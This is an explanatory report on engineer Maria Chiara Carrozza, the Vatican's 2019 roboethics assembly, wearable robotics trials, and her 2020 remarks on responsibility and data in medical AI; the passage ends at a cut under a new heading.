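# Maria Chiara Carrozza and the Vatican's 2019 assembly on roboethics

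## What was the Vatican's 2019 roboethics assembly, and did Carrozza speak there?

Maria Chiara Carrozza is an Italian engineer who builds robotic hands and exoskeletons, powered frames that a person wears to support or restore movement. For many years she was a professor of industrial bioengineering at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. She was also Italy's minister of education, universities and research from 2013 to 2014, and president of the National Research Council, the country's main public research body, from 2021 to 2025. By May 2026 she had moved to the University of Milan-Bicocca, according to a Sant'Anna School seminar notice, *The future of Biorobotics beyond AI* (2026).

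Machines that work on or beside the human body were also the subject of a February 2019 meeting at the Vatican, hosted by the Pontifical Academy for Life (the Academy), a Vatican body that studies ethical questions about human life and medicine. Pope John Paul II founded the Academy on 11 February 1994 at the suggestion of the geneticist Jérôme Lejeune. Its chancellor, Renzo Pegoraro, described its work to journalists in January 2019 (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the Presentation of the Letter of the Holy Father*, 2019). It then had 151 members, including doctors, scientists and theologians. It had worked mostly on subjects such as genetics, the human embryo, disability and the care of the dying. A new statute in 2016 pushed it towards work across disciplines and with other religions, and it later took up robots.

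Roboethics concerns what people owe one another when they design, make and use robots. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002, according to IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona. It differs from machine ethics, whose practitioners try to give robots moral principles of their own. Speakers at the Vatican's assembly argued about both.

### Why the Academy took up robots

The immediate prompt for the assembly was *Humana communitas* ("the human community"), a letter Pope Francis signed on 6 January 2019 for the Academy's 25th anniversary and addressed to its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia. Francis wrote that fraternity "remains the unkept promise of modernity", and asked why science that could let everyone live better was instead increasing inequality. Much of the letter has nothing to do with machines, but it does single out what Francis called emerging and convergent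 technologies: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which together let people intervene in living matter at ever smaller scales. He wanted the Academy to study these technologies closely before judging them. Paglia, presenting the letter to the press, took this to rule out ready-made answers drawn from an abstract theory.

Francis returned to the subject in person on 25 February, the day the workshop opened. *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2019) describes making tools to provide for oneself and others as a specifically human way of living in the world. He worried that devices that ought to improve the care of human life could end up determining what a life is worth. In response, he appealed to human dignity, the worth that every person has regardless of their health, abilities or usefulness.

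Francis also said that the phrase "artificial intelligence" may mislead, because automatic functions, however useful, remain different in kind from human knowledge and action. He wanted regulators and researchers to remember that a device can simulate a human capacity and still lack its human quality. Not everyone in the field would agree. He argued that consciousness and experience exceed the sum of a person's physical parts, but his main support was an axiom from his own earlier writing, that the whole is superior to the parts. That gives little reason for someone to change their mind if they think the right parts in the right arrangement are enough. Still, the address was not hostile to science. Francis said that brain research offers new clues about consciousness, and that theology would betray its own tradition if it clung to outdated concepts.

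Carlo Casalone, a Jesuit and former cardiologist who helped organise the workshop, had more practical concerns. In an interview with The Catholic Register (2019) a month beforehand, he mentioned cheap automated labour that threatens emerging economies, and African countries whose minerals go into the machines while the benefits go elsewhere. He also worried about armies using robots to hide their responsibility for killing, and about builders designing houses to suit robot vacuum cleaners better than people. He thought robots could greatly help old and sick people, but might also encourage a society to hand over the care of its most fragile members to machines.

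The Academy split the subject over two years, with robotics in 2019 and artificial intelligence in 2020. According to medische-ethiek.nl's *Pauselijke Academie voor het Leven, aankondiging*, the Academy considered the two fields distinct but closely related, with enough questions in each to fill an assembly. Agasso (2019), in Vatican Insider, described the robotics meeting as the first stage of a process that would run into 2020. The second meeting closed with the presentation of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a document of shared commitments. In practice the two subjects were not kept very separate, since speakers in 2019 talked about artificial intelligence constantly.

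### The workshop and its agenda

The general assembly ran from 25 to 27 February 2019 under the title "Roboethics: Humans, Machines and Health". Its public part was a workshop in the New Synod Hall on 25 and 26 February. The Academy's announcement, which medische-ethiek.nl carried, listed three sessions, on the state of the art in robotics, social and anthropological questions, and the use and ethics of robots in health care. According to the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics and Human Rights, whose director attended, the organisers wanted people who work in the field to identify the ethical questions, and hoped to propose some criteria and possibly recommendations.

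Laura Palazzani, a philosopher of law at LUMSA university in Rome and a member of the Academy, had laid out the ground at the January press conference. She drew on recent documents from UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, the European Commission's ethics advisers and Italy's national bioethics committee. International debate, she said, centred on these themes:

- the physical integrity and dignity of people, with risks weighed against benefits and harm kept to a minimum in the planning, testing and use of robots;
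- the limits of a robot's so-called autonomy, and whether a robot could be a moral agent or have any moral status;
- the relation between people and machines, including the danger of replacing human abilities that have no substitute and of becoming technically or psychologically dependent;
- responsibility, which might have to become something "shared" among builder, planner, designer, seller and user;
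- justice, and in particular the avoidance of a "robotic divide" between those who have access to the technology and those who do not;
- public information and democratic debate;
- shared and transparent governance.

Judging by Palazzani's sources, most of this could have come from any national ethics committee. The Academy hoped to add a specifically Catholic view, especially on the idea of an "electronic person" and on human responsibility as bodies and intelligence become more artificial.

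Paglia opened the workshop before an audience of more than 400. His theme was a new alliance between humanism and technology (Paglia 2019, in *Roboethics*), and he credited engineers with asking for it themselves. He argued that algorithms had proved harder to govern than people expected, partly because they are not anchored in a human body, as human thought is. He said there should be no machines for prayer, forgiveness or compassion, and that people would reason about machines with each other rather than with the machines.

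### What the speakers disagreed about

The engineers disagreed about what a robot is. Hiroshi Ishiguro, director of the Intelligent Robotics Laboratory at Osaka University, made Geminoid, a remote-controlled android in his own likeness. He wants a society in which humans and robots live together, and he favors giving robots human faces for a practical reason. He said in AgenSIR's *Robotics. Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2019) that the human mind exists to understand and deal with other humans, so a robot that looks human will be easier to deal with. He agreed that robots need an ethical code and expected it to be simpler than the human one because robots are simpler.

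Ishiguro's longer forecast caused more of a stir. He reasoned that the Earth or the Sun may one day fail, and that people will then have to live in space, where inorganic material will last better than flesh. He argued that human evolution should therefore aim to replace the body and achieve immortality. Copestake, in *How Pope Francis could shape the future of robotics*, a report for the BBC, says Ishiguro placed the change 10,000 years ahead. Giangravè (2019), in *Enthusiasm, Anxiety Percolate at Vatican Conference on Robotics and AI*, quotes him looking 100,000 years ahead. His argument assumes that a person can survive the loss of every organic part, an idea Paglia rejected as a terrible dream. Paglia told Copestake that body and soul cannot be separated, and that people love, embrace and communicate through the body.

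Reports differ on Ishiguro's explanation of why he felt welcome at the Vatican. According to Giangravè, Ishiguro said he had asked Vatican representatives whether it was acceptable to build a humanlike robot, and they had replied "Why not?" In the AgenSIR interview, he said people from Honda had asked, before the company developed its walking robot Asimo.

Aude Billard, a Swiss engineer whose robots catch objects in flight, sees robots as tools and had no interest in them as a new kind of companion. Like the washing machine, they take over dull work, relieving people whom societies have treated like machines for centuries. She showed videos of robots struggling to stand up. A robot can store enormous amounts of information but has trouble telling what matters, so people have to learn how to teach it. She said that if robots ever hurt people, "it will be because of us."

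Roberto Cingolani, then scientific director of the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia in Genoa, suggested that robots might amount to a "new species", with millions of machines sharing one collective intelligence. He offered this as a hypothesis and urged his listeners not to fear what they did not yet understand. His, Ishiguro's and Billard's positions raise different ethical questions. If Billard is right, the questions are all about makers and users, whereas a new species would raise questions about the machines too.

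Emmanuel Agius, a moral theologian who led the theology faculty at the University of Malta, argued that machines cannot be moral agents. The University of Malta (2019) recorded his keynote on robotics and Catholic theology, and sentences that reporters wrote down there also appear in his *New Challenges and Opportunities for Catholic Theological Reflection*. He starts from a traditional Catholic test, in which the goodness of an act depends on its object, intention and circumstances. A robot has no intentions of its own, because its goals come from the people who designed and programmed it. Without intention, there is no point in asking about the object and circumstances. So a robot's actions have no moral worth, and the moral question concerns its makers. For the same reason, a robot cannot be virtuous, since a person becomes just or prudent by repeating free acts, and these virtues cannot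 be installed.

Peter Opio, of the Kigali Institute of Management in Rwanda, reached a similar conclusion. Asked whether someone could program ethics into a robot, he said no, because a list of values is not the same as deliberation and a robot confined to its algorithms does not deliberate (The Catholic Register, *Robotics needs ethical guidelines, speakers say at Vatican meeting*, 2019).

Both arguments rest on the premise that nothing a machine does could count as intending or deliberating. Agius defends this premise by appealing to conscience and free will, so his defence will persuade people who already think that moral action requires those things. His own paper raises a more awkward problem, because it traces a robot's behaviour both to its designers and programmers and to what the system has learned since. The more a robot learns in use, the less its makers can foresee, and the harder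 it becomes to say that its acts are really theirs.

Palazzani's shared responsibility is one answer to that difficulty, but Agius did not trust the idea. He wrote that if robots, designers, engineers and programmers all share the responsibility, none of them is the ultimate source of the action, and the idea of responsibility becomes diluted. His worry was about a list that includes the robot, whereas Palazzani's includes only people: the builder, the planner, the designer, the seller and the user. Her version keeps responsibility among those who can answer for what they did, as Agius wanted. It does not specify, for a court or a hospital, how much responsibility each of the five bears. Agius also asked whether anyone can trace the causes of a robot's past actions, which matters here because without a record of those causes, each party could easily blame the next.

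A related argument was about whether robots should have rights. In 2017 a committee of the European Parliament had suggested treating some robots as electronic persons, and Agius noted that the idea had been widely attacked. Christiane Woopen, a professor of medical ethics at Cologne who chaired the European Commission's ethics advisers, told Copestake that her group opposed rights for robots, because rights such as dignity and autonomy belong to human beings, who set their own goals and can do good or evil, while robots serve purposes that people choose. Ishiguro thought that robots would get rights anyway, because people protect their friends and will want to protect a robot once it is a friend, as they already protect animals. Both could be right, since Ishiguro was predicting how people will feel and Woopen was saying who is entitled to rights. Ishiguro's comparison with animals is weaker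 than it looks, because people who defend animals usually point to the animal's suffering, and he told AgenSIR only that an android can mimic pain.

One practical question was how much care robots could take over. Ishiguro expects Japan's population to halve within 50 years and doubts that immigration will make up the difference, so he argued that robots will have to do some of the work, including looking after old people. Marita Carballo, president of Argentina's National Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, replied in effect that robots cannot do all of that work. She said that a robot cannot replace a hug or a look in the eye, and that people who turn to one for emotional satisfaction may end up more isolated.

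Agius took a middle position that is hard to reconcile with hers. He thought that robot caregivers could save old people from lonely lives and take over routine and strenuous tasks. But he would not speak of "artificial empathy", and he asked whether the real purpose of such machines was to free society from caring for the old. Neither he nor Carballo is on record as citing studies of old people who live with robots, though whether the machines relieve loneliness or deepen it is worth measuring. The exchange was mostly about robots as companions. The quoted speakers said little about devices that patients wear to walk again, which are closer to Carrozza's own work and raise different problems.

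### Whether Carrozza took part

No text or report of a talk by Carrozza at the 2019 assembly has turned up. The press accounts by Giangravè, Copestake and The Catholic Register do not name her, and her documented statement for the Academy came a year later.

The three accounts don't mention Carrozza, but this is only limited evidence that she didn't speak. The Catholic Register put the number of speakers at a dozen. The accounts name seven participants besides Paglia, and the Academy's announcement adds the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which leaves about four speakers unidentified. The announcement listed only the three people who had confirmed by then. As a builder of exoskeletons, Carrozza would most naturally have spoken in the session on health, and none of the reporters quoted anyone on prostheses or rehabilitation. However, a former government minister would have been an obvious speaker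 to mention, though the three reporters wrote in English for readers who may not have known her.

Carrozza was not among the speakers at the January press conference, who were Paglia, Pegoraro, Palazzani and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian who works on the ethics of technology. The best remaining evidence is probably the proceedings, the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Robo-Ethics Humans Machines and Health*, which Pliniana published in November 2020. The bookseller's description reprints part of Paglia's opening address but does not list the contributors.

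Carrozza certainly took part in the following year's events. The Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020) lists her beside Paglia and Benanti at the 25 February 2020 presentation of the Academy's meeting on artificial intelligence, and Mayaki's *Education in Algor-ethics essential to use of AI in medicine* (2020) covers her remarks for Vatican News. The 2019 workshop also opened on 25 February, and the same Academy held both meetings on closely linked themes. Her 2020 remarks could therefore easily be attributed to the wrong meeting, though nothing shows that anyone has made this mistake.

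Carrozza had links to these circles before 2019. In June 2017 the Sant'Anna School (2017) announced a seminar in Rome on the ethical challenges of artificial intelligence, organised by the Cortile dei Gentili, a forum of the Vatican's Pontifical Council for Culture for dialogue between believers and non-believers. Carrozza, then a member of the Italian parliament, was due to join a panel. Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, the council's president, was listed as a keynote speaker, along with Benanti and Floridi, and Cingolani was to moderate. The notice gives the date as 6 July in its headline and 6 June in its text, but the school published it on 18 June, so July must be right. Because the notice appeared before the event, it is evidence that she was invited, but not of anything she said there.

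## What does Carrozza think robots should do in care?

In 2017, the year of the Rome seminar, Carrozza also published *I robot e noi* ("Robots and us"), a book on robotics for general readers. It grew out of lessons she gave in 2016 at the School of Politics in Rome, after her time as a minister. Springer published an English version, *The Robot and Us*, dated 2019. On 14 September 2020 she gave a more personal interview to three sociologists, who later published it as *Intervista sulla robotica a Maria Chiara Carrozza* (Cipriani, Nocenzi and Sannella, 2023).

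Carrozza wrote that robotics is meant to get past human limits, but that research only moves those limits forward, with systems that are themselves finite and imperfect. The philosopher Fabio Fossa quotes this claim at length in his review of the Italian edition, *Recensione a "I robot e noi"* (Fossa, 2018). She thought films and novels had led people to imagine machines of unlimited power, and then to fear whoever can design them. She added that people can misuse a robot whatever its purpose, so engineers have to discuss its possible uses and their own responsibility.

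### From microrobots to rehabilitation

Carrozza came to robotics from physics and spent her early career on microrobots and very small sensors, partly for surgery. At about 35, as she was becoming an associate professor, she changed field. She told Cipriani and colleagues that she wanted to be useful to the most fragile people, with devices that would help them walk again, handle objects or speak.

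She also said that disability is a characteristic of society and not of the person, so it is up to the rest of us to develop the right tool for someone whose abilities differ. She was talking about children with dyslexia and other learning difficulties, and the idea suits them well, but it fits an exoskeleton less neatly. Carrozza did not compare exoskeletons with ramps, but a ramp changes the building for every wheelchair user at once, while an exoskeleton equips one person to cope with the building as it is.

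Carrozza calls her method "antidisciplinary", meaning that she looks at a problem without regard to the borders between subjects and then brings in specialists to solve it. In the preface to the English edition, she argues that society's problems never fit inside one discipline, but admits that students still have to learn one discipline thoroughly. She had worked this way herself, patenting devices with surgeons and directing clinical research at the Don Gnocchi Foundation, an Italian health-care charity, without being a doctor. This experience did not entitle her to tell neurologists how to do their job. If a robot is supposed to treat autism, she said, neuropsychologists have to judge the effects, because a roboticist can't.

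She also wanted proof that robots help the people who use them. She considers a walking aid effective if the wearer walks better or uses less energy. Benefit is harder to test in a classroom, where she would also measure whether the child accepts the robot and enjoys using it.

### How the hand and the exoskeleton work

An artificial hand has to carry signals both to and from the nerves. In the LIFEHAND trial in Rome in 2008, an amputee tested the Cyberhand, a prosthesis from the Sant'Anna School, through electrodes implanted in the arm. The electrodes picked up nerve signals as the patient tried to move, and the system turned them into movements of the prosthesis. Signals from the hand returned to the nerves as small electrical pulses, which the patient felt as sensation. Carrozza, who worked for years on artificial touch, sees this as the beginning of wearable robotics, in which the robot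 moves from outside the body onto it.

Sending touch signals from a prosthesis back to the wearer is harder than sending the wearer's commands to the prosthesis. Oddo, Raspopovic, Carrozza and colleagues tested a way to do it in *Intraneural stimulation elicits discrimination of textural features by artificial fingertip* (2016). They slid ridged plastic-like surfaces under an artificial fingertip. A sensor in the fingertip registered each ridge, a computer model of a nerve cell converted the signal into bursts of pulses, and an implanted electrode delivered them to the median nerve of a man who had lost his hand. He had to judge whether the two halves of a surface were equally coarse and, if not, which was coarser. He was right in 77 of 80 trials, where guessing would give about 27. He seems to have relied on the time between bursts, since the total number of pulses could not explain his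 answers.

That result is impressive, but it comes from one person under very controlled conditions. The surfaces moved at a fixed speed and pressure, whereas both vary when someone feels for keys in a pocket. A decade later, *Neural Interfaces for Bidirectional Sensory Restoration in Limb Prostheses* (2026) still lists the lack of natural feedback among the major limits of commercial prosthetic hands. Users often have to watch the hand to know how hard it is gripping.

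Exoskeletons can do without implants. One example is the Active Pelvis Orthosis, a 5.7-kilogram frame around the hips that Livolsi, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Bilateral hip exoskeleton assistance enables faster walking*, tested on people who had had a stroke. It works in four steps:

1. Sensors at the hips measure the angle of each leg.
2. Software follows the repeating pattern of those angles and estimates how far the wearer has got through the current stride.
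3. A computer calculates the torque, or turning force, to apply at that moment. It adds two bell-shaped curves, and a specialist sets the timing, height and width of each curve to suit the wearer's gait.
4. A motor pushes the thigh through a spring. The twist of the spring shows how much force is reaching the leg, and the controller corrects it a thousand times a second.

The spring has a stiffness of 220 newton-metres per radian, so the maximum torque of 16 newton-metres twists it by only about four degrees. The wearer feels the help as a direct push on the leg.

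The device infers the wearer's intended movement from one already under way, so it helps only people who can start a step themselves. It doesn't support their weight or balance. Six stroke survivors walked at 0.83 metres per second without it, 0.97 with it, and 0.84 when they wore it with the assistance switched off, so the motors increased their speed. They walked at 0.89 after taking it off, which suggests that practice explains part of the gain.

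Carrozza told Cipriani and colleagues that her group had tried for years to drive robots with alloys that change shape when heated, but found them too slow. She had started in 1991, and in 2020 electric motors were still the best option.

Carrozza also has a business connection to the field, as a founding partner of IUVO, a company that helped develop the pelvis orthosis. According to the Sant'Anna School's *IUVO srl*, the company started in 2015 as a spin-off of the school and in 2017 became the research partner of a joint venture between Comau, which makes industrial robots, and Össur, which makes prostheses. This connection is a reason to look for evidence on wearable robots from other sources, though it doesn't make her wrong about them.

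### Restoring, relieving and replacing

Carrozza discusses three different things a robot can do for people. One is to restore a lost ability. Her favourite example is the cochlear implant, developed by others, which lets profoundly deaf children hear. She did not use the word "dignity" in the interview. If dignity belongs to everyone whatever their abilities, a person who walks again gains more choice about how to live but no more worth. The distinction matters for patients the machine cannot help, because being unable to walk does not reduce their worth either.

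Using robots to restore movement also changes the therapist's work. In conventional gait training, several therapists may have to support one patient and move the patient's legs by hand. A robot can do this physical work, while the therapist fits the device, watches the patient and decides when to stop.

Devices that relieve a worker's body raise different questions, because the wearer is usually healthy and the employer usually pays. The Sant'Anna School says IUVO's MATE exoskeleton supports people who work with raised arms, and Carrozza explained that such a device compensates for gravity. The worker keeps the job and the skill, with less wear on the shoulders. But a manager could use the saved effort to demand a faster pace, so Carrozza's test of benefit would have to include the worker's health as well as output. Her examples came from manufacturing. A similar device for nurses, who lift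 and hold people all day, might be the least troubling robot in care, since the patient would still have a person at the bedside.

The third use Carrozza sees for robots is replacing people in dangerous tasks. She lists nuclear plants, minefields and the deep sea, where robots extend human reach. In 2020 she added bomb disposal and disinfection, which the Covid pandemic had made urgent. Carballo's objection at the Vatican, that a robot cannot replace a hug, hardly applies to a machine that disinfects an empty ward. Job losses are a more obvious worry. Carrozza argued that we should use robots where they help and not treat them as a threat for now, because they perform worse than people. She was judging the robots of 2020, so her argument weakens as robots improve.

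### Robots at home

The boundaries become less clear once robots leave factories and hospitals and become ordinary consumer goods, a change Carrozza calls the "socialisation of robotics". The day before the interview, she had seen a swimming pool attendant drop a cleaning robot into the water. She observed that the man, who used to clean with a net, had become the controller of a device. She thought sociologists should study such changes.

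In the book, Carrozza imagines a woman baking a cake with the help of a one-eyed robotic lamp that follows her hands, measures the ingredients, and praises or gently scolds her. Fossa warns in his review that people easily project human qualities onto such machines and that this mistake can do them real harm. An old person who lives alone might like the lamp more for its company than for its help with baking. Carrozza mentioned a robotic dog for pet therapy as a possible product, but she did not discuss whether a patient should come to depend on one.

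Carrozza said that the relation between people and social robots raises questions that have no engineering solution. She wanted designers and sociologists to work together so that robots would not spread bias, spy on people or steal their data. She also distinguished ethics from the public interest. Ethicists had done most of the work so far, some of it with her, and she approved of that. But she also wanted a secular approach based on whether a product harms the public or the individual citizen.

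Health workers have similar concerns. Morone, Pirrera and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics and Automated Systems in the Health Domain*, list the risks of "cold care", false friendship with a machine, and an unclear chain of responsibility. They surveyed 155 Italian health professionals, who rated their university training in the ethics of robotics below the midpoint of the scale and thought regulation most needed further study. The researchers recruited through social media, so the sample may over-represent people already interested in the subject.

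### An illustration: walking after a spinal injury

Suppose a patient, Marta, has an injury in the middle of her back and cannot move her legs. Her hospital offers an exoskeleton with motors at the knees. She holds a walker and shifts her weight forward, a sensor detects the swing of her thigh, and the motor bends and straightens her knee. A therapist stays beside her. She can stand, look people in the eye and cross a room, and she values this even though her wheelchair is faster.

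One morning the therapist sets the leg supports to the wrong length, so Marta's knees can't straighten fully. This overloads the motors, and the legs feel weak under her. The therapist helps her sit down before anything worse happens. On another day she wears shorts, and a support rubs her bare thigh, where she has little feeling and may not notice.

Both faults actually occurred in a trial of the ABLE exoskeleton by Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and colleagues (2025), *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability*, and neither caused lasting injury. The researchers classed the wrong adjustment as a "use error", which is accurate but draws attention to the therapist, when others could also have prevented it. The manufacturer could add a check that the knees straighten before the first step, and the hospital could require a second person to confirm the measurements.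 Palazzani's idea of shared responsibility is more useful when each party has a specific task like these. Carrozza's interviewers had prepared a question about human error, but the conversation turned to failed research, so the interview has no answer from her.

The trial also suggests what Marta could expect. Ten people with complete spinal injuries trained for ten sessions with the exoskeleton and ten sessions with their own unpowered leg braces, in random order. At the end, their median speed was 0.16 metres per second with the robot and 0.15 with the braces, which is no real difference. They had 17 adverse events with the robot and 31 with the braces, all minor, and nobody fell. All ten already knew how to use braces, which may have put the robot at a disadvantage, but the robot's manufacturer is among the authors' affiliations.

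### Is walking the hardest thing to restore?

Carrozza said in 2020 that help with walking was the most complex result to achieve, though exoskeletons were improving. Walking speeds in the ABLE trial support her view. Participants reached about a sixth of the 0.93 metres per second that Livolsi and colleagues cite as the threshold for walking freely outdoors after a stroke.

Larger bodies of evidence are more encouraging, but not consistently. *Can robot-assisted gait training improve walking and activity abilities* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 241 people who had spinal injuries. Those who trained with robots could walk roughly 45 to 50 metres further in six minutes than those who trained conventionally, and they needed less help, but their legs were no stronger. The distance figure comes from only three trials with 81 people, and about half of those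 people used a treadmill machine that could not be worn home. Patients with complete injuries, like Marta, gained no significant advantage. Few of the trials followed people for long, and the researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

Another review from the same year, *Robotic-Assisted Rehabilitation and Spinal Neuromodulation After Spinal Cord Injury*, reports almost the opposite pattern, with better balance and leg strength but no difference in walking speed or distance. The two reviews disagree about which abilities improve, so the trials behind them are probably too small to settle the question.

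*Efficacy of Wearable Exoskeleton for Gait Recovery in Patients With Stroke* (2025) was a larger trial. It enrolled 151 people, of whom 127 completed four weeks of training. One group had an hour of conventional gait training a day, and the other spent half of that hour in an exoskeleton. Both groups walked better afterwards, and the difference between them was not significant. A hospital might still choose the robot to reduce physical strain on its therapists, but it could not promise patients a better recovery on the basis of this trial.

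Walking is certainly hard. It is less clear whether it is harder than restoring a hand, because none of these studies compares the two and commercial hands still lack a proper sense of touch.

### Work she refuses

Asked whether she had ever faced a serious question of professional ethics, Carrozza named autonomous weapons, which she had debated in parliament. She had always turned down offers to work on weapons and remained firmly opposed to weapons that pick their own targets. But she had learned in parliament that the industrial and geopolitical questions were more complex than they looked from outside.

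Her other example, implants in the nervous system, was much closer to her own field. Such implants can treat a disability, but engineers could also use them to boost a healthy person's mental powers or to alter how someone feels emotion or pain. She said that almost any engineering discovery can do good or harm and that the line between them is not always clear. She responded by working only in biomedicine, which lets her avoid weapons but not the question of implants, since the same laboratory could build implants for either purpose.

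## What did Carrozza tell the Academy's press conference in 2020?

On 25 February 2020, Carrozza spoke to journalists at the Vatican about artificial intelligence in medicine, almost seven months before she talked to the sociologists about implants and weapons. The press conference was for the meeting "The 'good' algorithm?", and the Holy See Press Office published her statement with those of Paglia and Benanti.

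Carrozza hardly mentioned robots. She brought up wearable and implanted devices once, in a long list of uses for AI that also included diagnosis, remote care and robotic surgery. She described data as the fuel for all of these uses. With a large enough database, researchers can look for correlations and use them to forecast what will happen to a population or to one patient. Because some uses give more reliable results than others, she wanted different forms of validation for each. She said institutions should make sure that the methods rest on scientific evidence.

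### The doctor stays responsible

Carrozza's first principle was that medicine is a human prerogative and AI a tool that supports the professional, more in some fields than in others. AI must therefore not become a way to reduce the doctor's responsibility. She did not argue for the principle. It is easier to defend if it means that only a person can owe a patient something and answer for it, because accuracy has no bearing on that claim. If it means that only people are good enough at medicine, better software could disprove it. Benanti told the same press conference that some algorithms already diagnosed certain conditions more accurately than an average doctor.

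She also said that medical AI is not neutral, even if people sometimes think it is, because its designers make discretionary choices that can seriously affect health. She wanted people from different disciplines to compare views before such choices were made. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a well-known example. American health systems picked patients for extra care with a commercial program whose developers had used past health spending to measure illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the program passed over many of them. When Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, simulated the same selection with a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program had predicted spending quite accurately, but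 a doctor who saw only the final list could not have known that spending was the wrong thing to predict.

Carrozza took the law on informed consent as her model for relations among patient, doctor and technology. Under informed consent, a doctor explains a treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient may refuse. She didn't specify what a patient should be told about an algorithm, but presumably it would include that the hospital uses one, what it is for and how often it is wrong. Informed consent works less well for explaining why an algorithm reached its result, since doctors can't pass on an explanation they don't have.

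Her last demand on the profession was training in AI that crosses disciplines and continues throughout a doctor's career.

### Patients' data and equal access

On the sidelines of the press conference, according to Mayaki, Carrozza told Vatican Radio that society must guarantee human dignity and access to health care, and make sure that patients' data are used for good purposes and "not for business". Her prepared statement was milder. In it, she accepted that companies earn money from data and from the platforms that use them, and asked that this economy protect the individual and respect patients' fundamental rights. The two positions are not quite the same. Taken literally, the radio remark would rule out selling a diagnostic program trained on hospital records, even if every patient benefited. Carrozza probably meant to exclude only the sale of data for purposes unrelated to care, but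 she did not make that distinction.

She told the radio that diagnostic systems are open to ethnic, cultural and religious bias, so people need to understand how the algorithms work. She was fairly hopeful about employment. Benanti had warned that AI might end the middle class, but she expected the number and kind of jobs to change and thought the answer was to retrain workers. In another short interview that day, included in Rome Reports' *Artificial intelligence experts meet in Vatican to form pact on ethics* (2020), she asked for a guarantee of universal rights and said it was important "to protect the individual as part of the collective".

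She stressed equality most in the statement. Technology that only a few people can obtain creates "disvalue and inequality", she said, so it should reach everyone regardless of where they come from or what they earn. She praised "digital therapies", smartphone applications that guide people with serious chronic diseases towards healthier behaviour, but this example shows how difficult equal access is. Although an application can reach a village with no specialist, a patient without a smartphone cannot use it. It also collects the kind of daily personal data that she did not want companies to exploit.

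Carrozza finished by quoting Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who called herself "a technology optimist" on Twitter and said she believed in technology as a force for good. Carrozza said the same of herself, provided the technology is regulated and has an essential set of ethical values.

### Two meanings of algor-ethics

Benanti and Carrozza both used the idea of algor-ethics that day, but for different purposes. Benanti observed that a machine also chooses on the basis of values, but its values are numbers. If people want it to serve the common good, he argued, they have to express ethical values through those numbers, in a language the machine can use. He wanted "a way to make good and bad evaluations computable". Pope Francis took up the word three days later in a message to the Academy, calling algor-ethics a bridge by which ethical principles could enter digital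 technologies, according to Arocho Esteves's report for Catholic News Service, *Humanity, ethics must be at center of AI technology, pope says*.

A hospital program that sorts patients by risk shows what Benanti's version might involve. In training, its developers can penalise it ten times as heavily for missing a heart attack as for raising a false alarm. That ratio is a moral judgement written as a number. Opio had denied at the 2019 workshop that anyone could program ethics into a robot, but the developers can choose the ratio without the program having to deliberate. Benanti warned against the illusion that computers can solve human problems once someone has turned them into equations, so he cannot have thought the numbers would be enough.

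Carrozza told Vatican Radio that algor-ethics meant people should use their own intelligence, sensibilities and ethical principles "to take final decisions", and must know how the machine reached its result "and even enter into the process".

The two versions can work together, and someone has to choose Benanti's numbers anyway. They fail in different circumstances. A penalty in the training still has an effect when the only doctor on duty is exhausted, but it cannot help with a patient whose situation the developers never considered. A doctor might notice that such a patient is unusual. But Carrozza's version depends on doctors being able to see into the process, and Benanti told the same journalists that the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least.

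### When the advice is wrong

An invented case shows why this matters. Giorgio, aged 58, comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A program uses his records, heart tracing and blood results to estimate his risk of a heart attack in the next month at 1%. It recommends discharge for anyone below 2%. The doctor examines him, finds nothing alarming, agrees and sends him home. That night Giorgio has a heart attack, which leaves permanent damage. Nobody, including the manufacturer, can explain why the program's estimate was so low.

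It seems unfair to make the doctor answer for this, because answering for a judgement normally means giving reasons for it, and she has none to give for the score. Paglia told the press conference that medical work is increasingly split into parts that are hard to trace to any one person's control or will. If he was right, a rule that AI must never reduce the doctor's responsibility could leave her answering for decisions that engineers made years earlier.

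However, doctors have always relied on things they can't explain. Anaesthetists use gases whose action nobody fully understands. They can still answer for choosing the drug and dose and for watching the patient, because long experience has shown how often things go wrong. Giorgio's doctor can likewise answer for her examination, for whether she should have repeated the blood test, and for whether she would have discharged him without the program. It is harder for her to answer if her own evidence was evenly balanced and the score decided the matter. Her decision was then only as reliable as the program's record, which she can't check at the bedside.

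Hospitals do not always know it either. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had no way of noticing this because they saw the program's alerts one patient at a time.

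Carrozza's remarks on design and validation are a partial reply. The 2% threshold is a discretionary choice of the kind she described, because raising it sends home more patients with heart attacks and lowering it admits more healthy people. The manufacturer should answer for that choice, and the hospital for installing the program without checking it on its own patients. Carrozza said that AI must not subtract from the doctor's responsibility, which allows others to be responsible too. Dividing responsibility this way also avoids most of the dilution that Agius feared, since each party answers for a separate decision. Italy's National Bioethics Committee has since moved in a similar direction. Its opinion on care and AI, *Relazione di cura nell'era della IA* (Cantelmi, Gambino et al., 2026), proposes "distributed responsibility" together with institutional supervision and continuous human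 control.

The law is less settled. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Daniel Sokol, who reported this in the *BMJ* in September 2026, advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to have a better reason than that the system produced it. Giorgio's doctor could have done this without understanding the program.

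### Can training or design help doctors catch mistakes?

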